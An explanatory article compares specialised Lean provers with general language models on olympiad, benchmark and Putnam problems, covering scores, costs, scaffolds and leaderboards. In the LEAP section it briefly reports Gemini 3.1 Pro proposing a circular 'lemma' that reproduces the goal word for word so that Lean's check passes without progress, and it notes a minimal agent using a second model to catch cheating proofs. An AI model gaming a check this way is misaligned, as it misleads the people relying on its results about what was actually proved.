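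3. It ranked the groups, using a trained scoring model and the number of tests their programs failed.
4. It submitted the best candidates in rotation among the subtasks, starting with the hardest.

This earned 213 points in the live contest, around the middle of the field. Gold required about 360.

OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, its next general model. o3 wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken o3 the most computation. o3 scored 395.64. During training, it had learned to check a fast solution by writing a slow but simple one and comparing their outputs, which does some of the checking that o1-ioi's hand-built tests did.

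| System | Rating on the contest site CodeForces | Informatics Olympiad, 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | – |
| o1 with extra programming training | 1807 | 156, with submissions chosen at random |
| o1-ioi with its full strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

The submission limit greatly affected o1-ioi's score. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection strategy, it scored 362.14, just above the gold threshold. The model could already write programs good enough for gold, but it couldn't identify them. In mathematics, Lean can check which proofs are correct with little computation, so a Lean prover wouldn't have had o1-ioi's main weakness.

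The comparison also mixes the effect of generality with that of progress over time. OpenAI trained o3 with much more compute than o1, and the version tested on the Olympiad also had more recent training data. Specialising o1 to make o1-ioi, with the same base model, added 541 rating points, about three-quarters of them from the selection strategy. OpenAI didn't report specialising o3 in the same way, so we don't know how much it would have gained.

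Later work suggests that specialising can still help. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) took OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and added a strategy much like o1-ioi's, which groups and ranks candidate solutions, then submits them in rotation. The system reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 informatics olympiad problems, a first for an open-weight model. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) also specialises the training data and reinforcement learning.

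Stronger models may need less help from a scaffold. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested five models on the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, both in their developers' own coding agents and in a separate scaffold. The separate scaffold raised GLM 5.2's score from 20.7 to 32.0 points, but GPT-5.6 Sol's by only 2.0. Claude Fable 5 solved every problem in both setups, so the test can't show whether a better scaffold would help it on harder problems.

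### A moving target

o1-ioi competed in 2024, and by February 2025 OpenAI had a general model that beat it. A company that builds a specialist has to expect this, because far more money and computing go into general models.

OpenAI's Olympiad result shows how the money helps. Wei told Sequoia Capital that the core team was three people and that the final push took a couple of months. They could work quickly because other OpenAI teams had already built the base model and the systems for training and running it. Brown and Wei had both worked on Cicero, the Diplomacy program, and Brown recalled spending years on projects like that. With general models improving so fast, Brown no longer thought building a system for a single task was the best use of their time.

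General models have improved quickly. In 2025 no public general model scored more than 13 points at the Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, the investor Deedy Das gave the new problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and the specialist company Axiom, and reported full marks for all four, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. The contest therefore no longer distinguishes between the best systems of either kind. On PutnamBench, the specialist system Seed-Prover 1.5 had solved 581 of the 672 problems, and *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 solved all of them with a scaffold.

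However, developers of a specialist system can start again from a newer general model, and the extra training is usually small compared with the general model's own training. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes training Nemotron, a family of general models from the chip-maker NVIDIA, for Olympiad proofs. The resulting system officially scored 30 points in 2026, one above the gold cutoff but 12 below the best systems. The system's own grading model had estimated about 32.

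Total spending also overstates the general models' advantage, since general laboratories spend only part of their budgets on mathematics, while a company like Axiom can devote nearly all of its budget to it. Wei said that OpenAI's team chose informal proofs because they pose the same difficulties as many other tasks whose answers are hard to check. If the laboratories find better test cases outside mathematics, they may put less effort into the subject, which would make it easier for specialists to stay ahead.

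## When models are tested on the same Lean problems, which kind does better?

In five tests published in 2026, researchers gave individual models the same Lean statements to prove. General models usually did better than dedicated provers, especially when a problem came with unfamiliar definitions. The provers did respectably on contest problems, and one of them led a test of university mathematics. These tests compare models more directly than contest results do, because contest results also depend on each system's search, its tools and any help it got from people. But most of the provers were much smaller than the general models, and many were older, so the scores don't show how much specialising helped or hurt.

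### Single steps and whole exercises

The largest test, *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026), splits the published solutions to 3,015 exercises from B. P. Demidovich's *Problems in Mathematical Analysis* into 26,116 steps, or about nine per exercise. At each step, the model gets the facts that the solution has already established and has to prove the next one. It then gets that fact for the following step, even if it failed to prove it.

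One solution, for example, starts from an even function, for which f(x) = f(−x), and differentiates both sides. In simplified form, the task looks like this:

```
theorem even_derivative (f : ℝ → ℝ) (smooth : Differentiable ℝ f)
    (even : ∀ x, f x = f (-x)) :
    ∀ x, deriv f x = -deriv f (-x) := by
  sorry   -- the model replaces this line
```

The model only has to justify this step in Lean, not think of it or know where the solution is going.

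To limit the cost of testing general models, Xie and colleagues chose one step from each of 280 exercises, balanced by topic and by the length of a known Lean proof. They also asked each model to prove the complete exercises without the intermediate steps. Every model had eight attempts at each task, with up to 8,192 tokens per attempt.

| Model | Kind | Steps solved | Whole exercises solved |
|---|---|---|---|
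| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 87.9% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General | 87.9% | 13.9% |
| Kimi K3 | General, open | 81.1% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | General, open | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | General, open | 65.0% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7 billion weights | Dedicated | 39.6% | 5.7% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8 billion weights | Dedicated | 39.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimina-Prover, 8 billion weights | Dedicated | 35.7% | 4.3% |

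On single steps, every general model beat every prover by at least 25 percentage points. The order is less clear for whole exercises. The three provers proved between 12 and 20 exercises, with Goedel-Prover-V2 proving the most. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 did much better, proving 60 and 39, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro proved 14 and GLM-5.2 proved 9. Differences of a few exercises could easily be due to chance.

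The two weaker general models had trouble with long proofs even when they had to prove only a single step. When the known proof of a step was one or two lines long, each of the five general models solved at least 97% of the steps. When it was 16 lines or more, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 66% and GPT-5.6 Sol 60%, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 solved only about 12%.

The token limit may have contributed, because a model that reasons at length can run out of tokens before it finishes the proof. Klingner and colleagues set a limit twice as high, at 16,384 tokens. Three open general models (Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2) still often failed to produce a usable proof, partly because they exceeded the limit and returned nothing.

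Even the best general models were much worse at assembling a proof than at justifying its steps. On integrals, for example, the five general models solved between 73% and 93% of the steps, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each proved only one of the 40 whole exercises, and the others proved none. The dedicated provers did poorly even on individual steps, solving between 32% and 35% of the full set of 26,116. Lean's standard automatic tactics alone solved 11%.

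Some of the provers' failures may have had little to do with mathematics. The test used a 2026 version of Lean, while the provers date from 2025. It also counted answers as failures if they weren't in a particular data format. GPT-5.6 Sol may have had a small advantage, because Xie and colleagues used it to translate the steps into Lean. But Claude Opus 4.8 did just as well on the steps without that advantage.

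### Unfamiliar definitions

Klingner and colleagues at the University of Washington tested 14 models on 50 self-contained problems from miniF2F and 50 theorems from miniCTX that depend on definitions supplied with them. Three of the models were specialised for Lean: two sizes of Goedel-Prover-V2, and Leanstral, from the company Mistral. Each model made 32 independent attempts at every problem. In a separate run, each model had up to 32 tries per problem and saw Lean's error messages after each failure.

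The specialised models did respectably on miniF2F. When models were given error messages, Leanstral and the larger Goedel-Prover-V2 scored above average, though Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 92%. On miniCTX, all three specialised models fell far behind. When attempts were independent, they trailed the weakest general model by more than 20 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best miniCTX score, 86% with error messages.

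Klingner and colleagues suggest that the specialised models may have *overfitted*, learning patterns peculiar to one kind of problem and doing worse on others. Contest problems in miniF2F come with almost no context, so a prover trained mostly on them gets little practice at reading and using new definitions.

A fault in the test makes the Goedel results less reliable. A model's score should rise with more attempts, but both Goedel models' scores stayed flat. Klingner and colleagues suspect that the temperature setting, which controls how much a model's answers vary, didn't take effect. If so, the 32 attempts were nearly identical, and the Goedel models effectively had only one. All the models also got the same short prompt, although Goedel-Prover-V2's developers designed the model to work with a particular prompt.

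The fault probably doesn't explain the whole gap. It didn't affect Leanstral, which was also far behind on miniCTX. It should also matter less when the model sees error messages, because each failure changes the prompt, but the smaller Goedel model still came last on miniCTX with them.

The general models may have had an advantage of their own, because one released in 2026 could have trained on published proofs of the sampled miniCTX theorems. These theorems have names from Mathlib, such as `PadicInt.valuation_mul`, and the benchmark dates from 2024.

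Individual scores are also imprecise because each benchmark has only 50 problems. On miniCTX, switching from independent attempts to attempts with error messages raised Claude Opus 4.7's score by 22 points and lowered Gemini 3 Flash's by 24. A 20-point gap between two models would therefore be weak evidence that one is better. The fact that all three specialised models scored below all 11 general ones is stronger evidence.

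The small provers didn't score especially well for their cost either. The most accurate general models cost up to 7.5 cents per attempt. On miniF2F, each extra cent per attempt was associated with a score more than 3 points higher. Klingner and colleagues used this trend to predict each model's score from its cost. With independent attempts, Nemotron 3 Super scored 24 points above its predicted score, and the two Goedel models scored 15 and 17 points below theirs. Error messages reduced the Goedel models' shortfall to between 10 and 14 points.

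The Goedel models would normally cost more to run, because the university's computing cluster charged $0.90 an hour for each processor, when the market rate was about $3.48. With error messages, Leanstral scored 21 points higher than predicted, but its cost counted as zero because Mistral was offering it for free.

### The same mathematics in two forms

A model might do badly on miniCTX because the mathematics is harder, not because the definitions are new. In *TaoBench*, Taylor and colleagues separate these explanations by stating each exercise twice, once with Tao's definitions and once with Mathlib's.

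The provers averaged 26 points lower with Tao's definitions than with Mathlib's, and the gap was larger on exercises that needed many new definitions. On exercises that needed none, they averaged 67% with Tao's definitions and 68% with Mathlib's. On those that needed ten or more, they averaged 6% and 53%. The latter exercises were somewhat harder even with Mathlib's definitions, but the change of definitions had a much larger effect.

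One exercise asks for a proof of *backwards induction*, which says that if a property holds for a number n, and holds for m whenever it holds for m + 1, then it holds for every number up to n. The 32-billion-weight Goedel-Prover-V2 proved this in 64 of 128 attempts with Mathlib's natural numbers and in none of 128 with Tao's.

Tao builds the natural numbers from zero and an operation that gives the next number, and defines m ≤ n to mean that n = m + a for some a. Mathlib already has lemmas about order, but with Tao's definitions the prover has to prove such facts itself. Proofs in Tao's version can therefore be longer as well as unfamiliar, so the drop in scores isn't due only to inflexibility.

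Mathlib's definitions aren't always easier. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved the squeeze theorem, which is about a function trapped between two others with the same limit, in 2 of 128 attempts using Tao's definition of a limit, but never using Mathlib's more abstract one.

Some provers made little use of the definitions in the prompt. When Taylor and colleagues removed them, Kimina-Prover still solved 30 exercises, down from 33. Goedel-Prover-V2 used them more, and its larger version solved 46 exercises without them, down from 74.

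General models had a smaller advantage here than on miniCTX. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 solved 78 exercises with Tao's definitions and 97 with Mathlib's, using 8 attempts at each exercise. The larger Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 74 and 109, using 128 attempts at each. GPT-5.1's lead on Tao's version came entirely from set theory, where it solved 41 of 64 exercises and Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 25. On the other 86 exercises, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 49 and GPT-5.1 solved 37. GPT-5.1 would probably have solved more with 128 attempts, but the results don't suggest that general models handle every new definition better.

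### Unfinished proofs from real projects

The work that Lean users need done is messier than textbook exercises. People who formalise mathematics often leave gaps in their proofs, marked `sorry`, to fill in later. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) collected these gaps from 78 public Lean projects and tested models on 1,000 recent ones. More than half came from projects to formalise particular theorems or theories, and the rest came from sources such as course materials and software tools. Because the gaps were still open, models were less likely to have seen the answers in training.

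| Model | One attempt | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11.0% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.8% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2% | 13.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion weights | 2.7% | 11.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 5.0% | 8.1% |
| Kimina-Prover, 8 billion weights | 1.8% | 7.7% |
| Fixed list of Lean tactics | 8.4% | – |

Kimina-Prover filled fewer gaps in 32 attempts than a fixed list of Lean's automatic tactics, which needs no language model. All the scores are low, perhaps partly because some of the gaps are impossible to fill. Nobody knows how many are impossible, but all the methods combined, including some that used error messages, filled only 35.7% of the gaps.

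Both provers did relatively better on projects that collect benchmark problems, which fits the idea that they overfitted to contests. Letson and colleagues say the provers may also have done poorly because they were trained on older versions of Lean and had learned to prove whole theorems rather than fill a gap in the middle of a proof. Developers could fix both problems by retraining the provers, without making them less specialised.

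One gap came from a project on Brownian motion, a model of random movement. The project defines a type of path that may jump but is continuous from the right and has a limit from the left. The task was to show that the squared length of such a path has the same two properties. Goedel-Prover-V2 outlined a proof but left `sorry` at every step. Gemini 3 Flash, which could see Lean's error messages, worked from the project's definition and proved the two properties separately.

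Comparing Goedel-Prover-V2 with Qwen 3 comes closest to showing what extra training in Lean does, because Goedel-Prover-V2 started from a Qwen3 model. Goedel-Prover-V2 did worse than Qwen 3 with one attempt and better with 32, which could mean that training in Lean made its attempts more varied but less reliable. However, the results could also reflect a difference in model size, since Qwen 3 comes in several sizes, or the very different amounts the two models wrote.

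Letson and colleagues report the total tokens each model wrote. If those totals cover 32 attempts at each of the 1,000 gaps, Qwen 3 averaged about 200 tokens per attempt and Goedel-Prover-V2 about 2,100. GPT-5.2 averaged only 260 and Claude Opus 4.5 about 530, so they can't have written out much reasoning, yet both beat Goedel-Prover-V2. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 20,000 and Gemini 3 Pro about 14,000, which may explain much of their lead over the other general models.

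GPT-5.2 was also cheaper than Goedel-Prover-V2. Its run cost $313 and filled 132 gaps, while Goedel-Prover-V2's cost up to $1,227 and filled 113.

### Where a dedicated prover won

*MathAdv* is the main evidence on the other side. For *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) gathered university-level problems from 13 areas of mathematics, including topology, logic and probability. The 32-billion-weight Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 21.9% of them, about twice as many as GPT-5.4, with 10.6%. Two general models from DeepSeek, R1 and V3.2, proved 10.9% and 5.3%. (The breakdown by subject gives R1 14.4%, still well below Goedel-Prover-V2.)

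GPT-5.4 seemed to know much of the relevant mathematics. When Yuan and colleagues asked which theorem or idea would be most useful for a problem, it chose correctly 83% of the time. When they turned some of the problems into questions with a definite answer, it got 64% right. They conclude that general models can often work out the mathematics but fail to express it as a valid Lean proof. Hints in ordinary language helped the two DeepSeek models but made two older versions of Goedel-Prover perform worse.

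Goedel-Prover-V2 and GPT-5.4 each had 32 attempts, but only Goedel-Prover-V2 then had two rounds of correction. In a separate experiment, giving GPT-5.4 Lean's error messages raised its score from 9.1% to 13.8%. That is still well below 21.9%, so unequal feedback probably explains only part of the gap. The limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt may explain some of the rest.

Goedel-Prover-V2 did best in number theory, where it proved 7 of 10 problems, and linear algebra, where it proved 13 of 20. It also beat GPT-5.4 across the remaining subjects, proving 17% of the problems to GPT-5.4's 8%. Most of the older dedicated provers did much worse than Goedel-Prover-V2, scoring between 9% and 13%, about the same as GPT-5.4. The result therefore favours Goedel-Prover-V2 more than dedicated provers in general.

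The same two models ranked in the opposite order in a University of Washington test on miniCTX, where GPT-5.4 came just behind the leaders and Goedel-Prover-V2 was near the bottom. This may be because Yuan and colleagues used Mathlib's definitions wherever they could, while miniCTX tests how well a model uses material supplied with the problem. GPT-5.1 and Goedel-Prover-V2 showed a similar pattern in *TaoBench*.

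But definitions can't fully explain the gap, because *ProofGap* also relies on Mathlib's definitions and general models were still far ahead there. Xie and colleagues tested newer general models and a smaller version of Goedel-Prover-V2, and both choices could have widened the gap.

Yuan and colleagues also had experts reword 30 problems while keeping the underlying mathematics the same. For example, one original problem describes a triangle as the set of all weighted averages of three points, and the new version describes it as the smallest convex set containing them. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved six problems only in their original form and none only in the new form. GPT-5.4 solved two only in the original form and one only in the new form. This is weak evidence that Goedel-Prover-V2 relied more on familiar wording than GPT-5.4 did, because it also solved more problems overall and so had more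 successes that rewording could turn into failures.

### Size, age and missing provers

Most of the provers in these tests have between 7 and 32 billion weights, while the open general models tested at the University of Washington had between about 120 billion and several hundred billion. Size seems to matter most for unfamiliar definitions, where general models also have their clearest advantage. In *TaoBench*, going from 8 to 32 billion weights raised Goedel-Prover-V2's score by 12 points with Tao's definitions but by only 2 with Mathlib's. Some of the apparent benefit of general training may therefore come from size.

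A larger model doesn't always need more computing per token, though. Nemotron 3 Super has 120 billion weights but uses only about 12 billion of them for each token, fewer than the larger version of Goedel-Prover-V2 uses. Nemotron still did much better on miniCTX, although the suspected temperature fault makes that comparison less certain.

The strongest provers are missing from all five sets of results. The tests used the 7-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 or older DeepSeek provers, not the 671-billion-weight version. None of them includes scores for Aristotle, Seed-Prover 1.5 or AxiomProver. Letson and colleagues explain that companies often restrict access to such systems and don't allow systematic testing. These systems also rely on extensive search and planning, so testing their models alone would miss much of what they can do.

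The general models were often newer as well. *ProofGap* compares provers from 2025 with general models from as late as July 2026. The general models in *TaoBench* date from late 2025, and the larger Goedel-Prover-V2 was roughly level with them. A prover built on a 2026 general model might catch up again. But the tests don't include more recent general models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which might have widened the gap.

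These differences matter much less to someone choosing among the models publicly available in mid-2026 than to a developer deciding whether to train a general model further on Lean. For work that involves a project's own definitions, a strong general model was the better choice, and it wasn't necessarily more expensive. *MathAdv* includes one before-and-after comparison, in which further training raised DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 from 1.25% to 11.25%, but the model was already a prover before that training. None of the five tests compares a general model with a copy of itself given extra Lean training, so they can't show whether the provers lost because they were specialised or because they started from weaker models.

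## When whole systems compete, does specialised training still matter?

The strongest specialists (Aristotle, Seed-Prover 1.5 and AxiomProver) are complete systems that may run for hours on one problem. A fair comparison is with a general model that has similar planning, search and tools. Several groups have now built such systems around general models, and the best match or beat the specialists on many of the same Lean problems.

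### The 2025 Putnam Competition

The most useful comparison comes from the 12 problems of the December 2025 Putnam Competition. AxiomProver proved eight of them in Lean by the end of the contest and the other four over the following days, according to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*. The first eight proofs took nearly 22 hours of running time in total, so the system must have worked on several problems at once. ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 proved 11 problems and Harmonic's Aristotle proved 10.

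Two systems built from general models later proved all 12 problems. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, which Project Numina announced about six weeks after the contest. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, which a team led by Google researchers presented in June 2026. The table compares running times on the ten problems that all five systems proved, and on problem A5, which Seed-Prover and Aristotle never proved.

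| System | Weights | Problems proved | Hours on the ten shared problems | Hours on A5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | Fine-tuned for Lean | 10 | 19.6 | – |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Fine-tuned for Lean | 11 | 34.0 | – |
| AxiomProver | Not public | 12 | 34.2 | 8.6 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | General | 12 | 25.7 | 34.0 |
| LEAP | General | 12 | 10.7 | 2.0 |

The times are only a rough guide to efficiency. Numina-Lean-Agent did one thing at a time, while a system that runs many agents in parallel can do far more work in an hour.

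Small differences in the number of problems proved don't mean much either. When Kung and colleagues ran Aristotle themselves, with two runs per problem, it proved nine. These included B4, which it had missed before, but not B5 and B6, which it had previously proved.

### How Numina-Lean-Agent works

Numina-Lean-Agent starts from Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.5 as its model. Liu and colleagues didn't fine-tune any model. Instead they gave Claude a set of tools and let it choose when to use them:

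- *Access to Lean.* Claude can look at the proof state anywhere in a file, read error messages and try several tactics at the same point.
- *Library search.* Claude describes a theorem in English, and a search agent looks for it in Mathlib and other Lean libraries.
- *An informal prover.* One copy of Gemini 3 Pro writes a proof in prose and another checks it three times. If any check fails, the first copy revises the proof, for up to 20 rounds.
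- *A discussion partner.* Claude can ask another general model for ideas when it gets stuck.

The informal prover made the biggest difference. The system proved 11 of the 12 problems with it and 4 without it. On problem B4, Liu and colleagues also compared revising one prose proof with writing a new one each time. Revision led to a complete Lean proof after 5 rounds, but 10 separate attempts did not produce one.

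The last problem, A5, is the one about permutations that took AxiomProver 2,054 lines of Lean. It asks which pattern of rises and falls the most permutations share, and the hard part is proving that the answer is the alternating pattern. Claude repeatedly got stuck on this lemma. Liu and colleagues suspected that the conversation had become so long that Claude was losing track of its instructions. The solution was a *subagent*, a separate process that worked only on the lemma, starting from an informal hint by GPT-5.2.

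A5 cost about $1,000 and B6 about $300. The default was about $50 for each of the other problems, so the whole set cost up to about $1,800.

Because this score came after the contest, people could have adjusted the system to suit the problems. Joseph Myers, one of the mathematicians who had graded AlphaProof's Olympiad proofs, argued in an online discussion that if people had chosen the budgets and the subagent method after watching earlier attempts fail, the result would be closer to a collaboration between humans and AI. Liu (2026), in *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025*, replied that the team had worked out the budgets only after the proofs were finished, and that the agent had split off the lemma on its own. The paper gives a somewhat different account, in which the team adopted subagents because several earlier experiments had failed.

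The score of 12 out of 12 is therefore weaker evidence than a result obtained during the contest. AxiomProver proved eight problems during the contest, while Numina-Lean-Agent has no results from that period. But Numina-Lean-Agent proved 11 problems without subagents, which matches Seed-Prover's score.

Numina-Lean-Agent can also do jobs that a pure prover can't. Two people used it to formalise a recent paper on the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, a family of results in analysis, and produced over 8,000 lines of Lean in less than two weeks. When the agent detected that a formal statement was false, it added the missing assumption. AlphaProof could have disproved such a statement but not repaired it. The agent still had trouble with some details that mathematicians rarely think about. It failed on one proof only because it couldn't convert between Lean's real numbers and its separate type for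 non-negative reals, and it succeeded once people handled the conversion beforehand.

### How LEAP works

LEAP gives a general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much more rigid procedure:

1. Gemini tries to prove the goal directly. It writes an informal proof, translates it into Lean and revises it using Lean's error messages.
2. If that fails, Gemini plans a way to derive the goal from simpler lemmas.
3. It turns the plan into a Lean sketch, with `sorry` allowed only in the new lemmas, and Lean checks it.
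4. Another call to a general model judges whether the lemmas are really easier than the goal. If they aren't, LEAP rejects the plan and tries another.
5. LEAP repeats the process for each lemma.

LEAP records all of this in a graph. A goal may have several plans, and only one has to succeed, but a plan succeeds only when LEAP has proved every lemma in it. Different plans can share a lemma, so LEAP doesn't have to prove it twice.

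The review in step 4 can be essential. LEAP proved A5 within two runs with the review, but failed in all eight runs without it. In one failed attempt, Gemini expanded the definitions in a goal, then proposed a lemma that reversed the expansion and reproduced the original goal word for word. Lean accepted this because the sketch was logically valid. Gemini often did much the same in AlphaProof Nexus.

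Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own proved none of the 12 Putnam problems in 128 attempts at each, and neither did the 32-billion-weight Goedel-Prover-V2. Gemini came out in February 2026, after several groups had published solutions, so its training data may have included some of them. Even if it did, Gemini still couldn't write any of the proofs in one go.

### Lean-IMO-Bench

Kung and colleagues also introduced Lean-IMO-Bench, a set of 60 Olympiad-style problems, half "basic" and half "advanced", that Lean experts formalised by hand. The table shows numbers of problems, converted from the published percentages. The two bare models had 128 attempts at each problem, and the complete systems had two runs. Hilbert is an earlier system in which a general model plans and Goedel-Prover-V2 helps write the Lean code.

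| System | Basic (of 30) | Advanced (of 30) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 alone | 3 | 0 | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 6 | 1 | 12% |
| Hilbert | 11 | 2 | 22% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 | 7 | 33% |
| Aristotle | 23 | 6 | 48% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 | 13 | 60% |
| LEAP with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 | 17 | 70% |

Kung and colleagues describe LEAP as raising general models from under 10% to 70%, but Gemini's baseline was about 12% with 128 attempts and about 2% with one. LEAP scored well above Aristotle, the specialised system that had reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad. Its lead came almost entirely from the advanced problems. The same team built both LEAP and the benchmark, which may have favoured LEAP, but Numina-Lean-Agent, from a different group, also beat Aristotle.

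The scaffold and the model both affected results greatly. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, LEAP solved 42 problems and Numina-Lean-Agent solved 20. Switching Numina-Lean-Agent's main model to Claude Opus 4.5 raised its score to 36, though part of that gain may be because the system was built around Claude.

A better model may also depend less on the scaffold. On the basic problems, LEAP solved 12 more than Numina-Lean-Agent when both used only Gemini, but only 4 more (27 to 23) when both used Claude with Gemini as a discussion partner. The LEAP result comes from a single evaluation, so the exact gap is uncertain.

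The graph contributed less than the rest of LEAP's procedure. Without shared lemmas, LEAP still solved 34 of the 60 problems, more than Aristotle's 29.

### How simple can the scaffold be?

In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which parts of a scaffold are necessary. Their agent asks a general model for a complete proof and has Lean check it. If the proof fails, the model gets the errors and tries again, up to 50 times. The agent also keeps short notes on what it has learned from failed attempts. It can search Mathlib and the web before each attempt, and a second model checks successful proofs for cheating.

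With Claude Opus 4.5, this agent proved 54.7% of PutnamBench in one run per problem. Goedel-Prover-V2 had proved 13.0% with 184 attempts at each problem. Hilbert scored about the same as the minimal agent in a single run, but needed about 100 times as many tokens.

Seed-Prover 1.5 remained well ahead, with 87.9%. It also led on the graduate algebra problems, solving 80% of FATE-H and 33% of FATE-X, compared with 66% and 24% for the minimal agent. Seed-Prover could spend up to ten days per problem on an H20, an Nvidia AI processor. The minimal agent cost $12.60 per problem on average across all its benchmarks.

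Requena and colleagues added the agent's parts one at a time on 100 PutnamBench problems. Without feedback, each of the general models they tried solved around 5% with 20 attempts. Letting the model revise its last proof produced the largest gain, followed by adding memory. When the model kept notes, it proved 7% more theorems on average and cost 20% less than when it was shown its last five attempts. Search helped least, so it is less likely that the agent did well mainly by finding Putnam solutions online, although web search made this possible.

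### The current leaderboards

Specialised and general systems are now level on PutnamBench. Logical Intelligence's Aleph, a specialised system, had proved 500 of 660 problems by the end of November 2025, at about $23 per solved problem. It reached 668 of 672 in early January, when the average cost was about $68. Aleph and GPT-5.6, a general model with a scaffold, have both since solved the whole set.

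ProofBench, a test of advanced undergraduate and graduate problems, is nearly as saturated. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) lists these results for its 100 private problems on October 29, among others:

| System | Kind | Score | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | General model | 100% | $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General model | 100% | $0.96 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | General model | 100% | $2.70 |
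| Aleph | Specialised system | 100% | $9.35 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | General model | 99% | $0.23 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | General model | 99% | $0.78 |
| Aristotle | Specialised system | 86% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General model | 26% | $0.78 |

The general models had only ProofBench's simple search and code tools. Aleph and Aristotle used their own systems and could write separate lemmas, while the general models had to fit everything into one proof. Aristotle also searched the web on 60 of the problems, and Vals AI had no way to turn this off.

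Aleph's perfect score came from a second run with a limit of $500 per problem. The first run, with a limit of $75, scored 99%. The extra problem solved in the second run, in algebraic geometry, cost $113. Aristotle proved it too, after developing about 450 lines of supporting theory.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 12 out of 12 on the Putnam with LEAP, scored only 26% here with simple tools. Gemini 4 Argon scored 99% with the same tools. At this level, a better general model can make an elaborate scaffold unnecessary.

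Specialists look stronger on harder material. In May 2026, Logical Intelligence listed results on 41 theorems from recent research papers. Aleph proved 14, while Aristotle, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 each proved 7. The general models that now lead ProofBench came out later, so Aleph may no longer be ahead.

More recently, in November 2026, AxiomProver ranked first on lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, with 264 problems solved. The problems come from a public collection of hard theorems, most of which have a known informal proof. AxiomProver's solved problems include the Jordan curve theorem, which says that a closed loop that never crosses itself divides the plane into exactly two regions. They also include the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a famous problem about sets that contain a line segment in every direction, which Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had recently proved. Seed-Prover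 led an earlier version of the ranking with 45 problems solved.

These rankings are evidence of what the specialists can do, but they are weaker evidence that general models can't do the same. Participants choose which problems to attempt and how much to spend, so a company can rise in the rankings through persistence. The choice of problems also isn't neutral. According to lean-eval, the organiser usually left out problems that Aristotle could solve with a single query, and hoped that most of the rest would be too hard for the general models available at launch.

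### Specialised weights and specialised scaffolds

LEAP uses a general model, but it works only in Lean, and its whole procedure is designed for proving theorems. Numina-Lean-Agent is more flexible, but it also relies on tools built for Lean. These hand-built scaffolds are a form of specialisation too, and without them the same general models did very badly on the Putnam problems. The results therefore count against specialised training more than against specialised systems.

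But much of what the scaffolds contribute isn't specific to Lean. Numina-Lean-Agent gained most from a tool that writes and checks ordinary prose. The minimal agent gained most from revising its work and keeping notes, which would be just as useful in programming. This may be why newer general models, trained to work as agents on long tasks, need less of a scaffold to do well in Lean.

Kung and colleagues' results also suggest that specialised training can leave a model less able to use a scaffold. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and Goedel-Prover-V2 one attempt at each basic problem in Lean-IMO-Bench, followed by up to 20 revisions based on Lean's error messages. Gemini solved 11 of the 30 problems this way, compared with 6 when it had 128 separate attempts at each. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 2, compared with 3. It was trained to correct a proof only twice, so 20 revisions may have been unfamiliar.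 The result may also not apply to the models inside Aristotle or Seed-Prover. Nobody has published a test of those models in LEAP, or of an untuned model in their scaffolds.

General models have had some Lean training too. In the minimal agent, Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as Gemini models. Requena and colleagues traced much of the gap to Gemini importing files that didn't exist or belonged to older versions of Lean and Mathlib. Such mistakes made up 33% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors and 0.4% of Claude Opus 4.5's. Even when a scaffold's builders report no fine-tuning, the model's developer may have trained it heavily on Lean.

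Putting the specialisation in the scaffold makes the model easy to replace. Kung and colleagues switched LEAP to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and it solved 26 of the basic problems, one more than before, without their having to do any training themselves. The developers of a fine-tuned prover would have to repeat the training to switch models.

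## Which kind of system has solved open problems?

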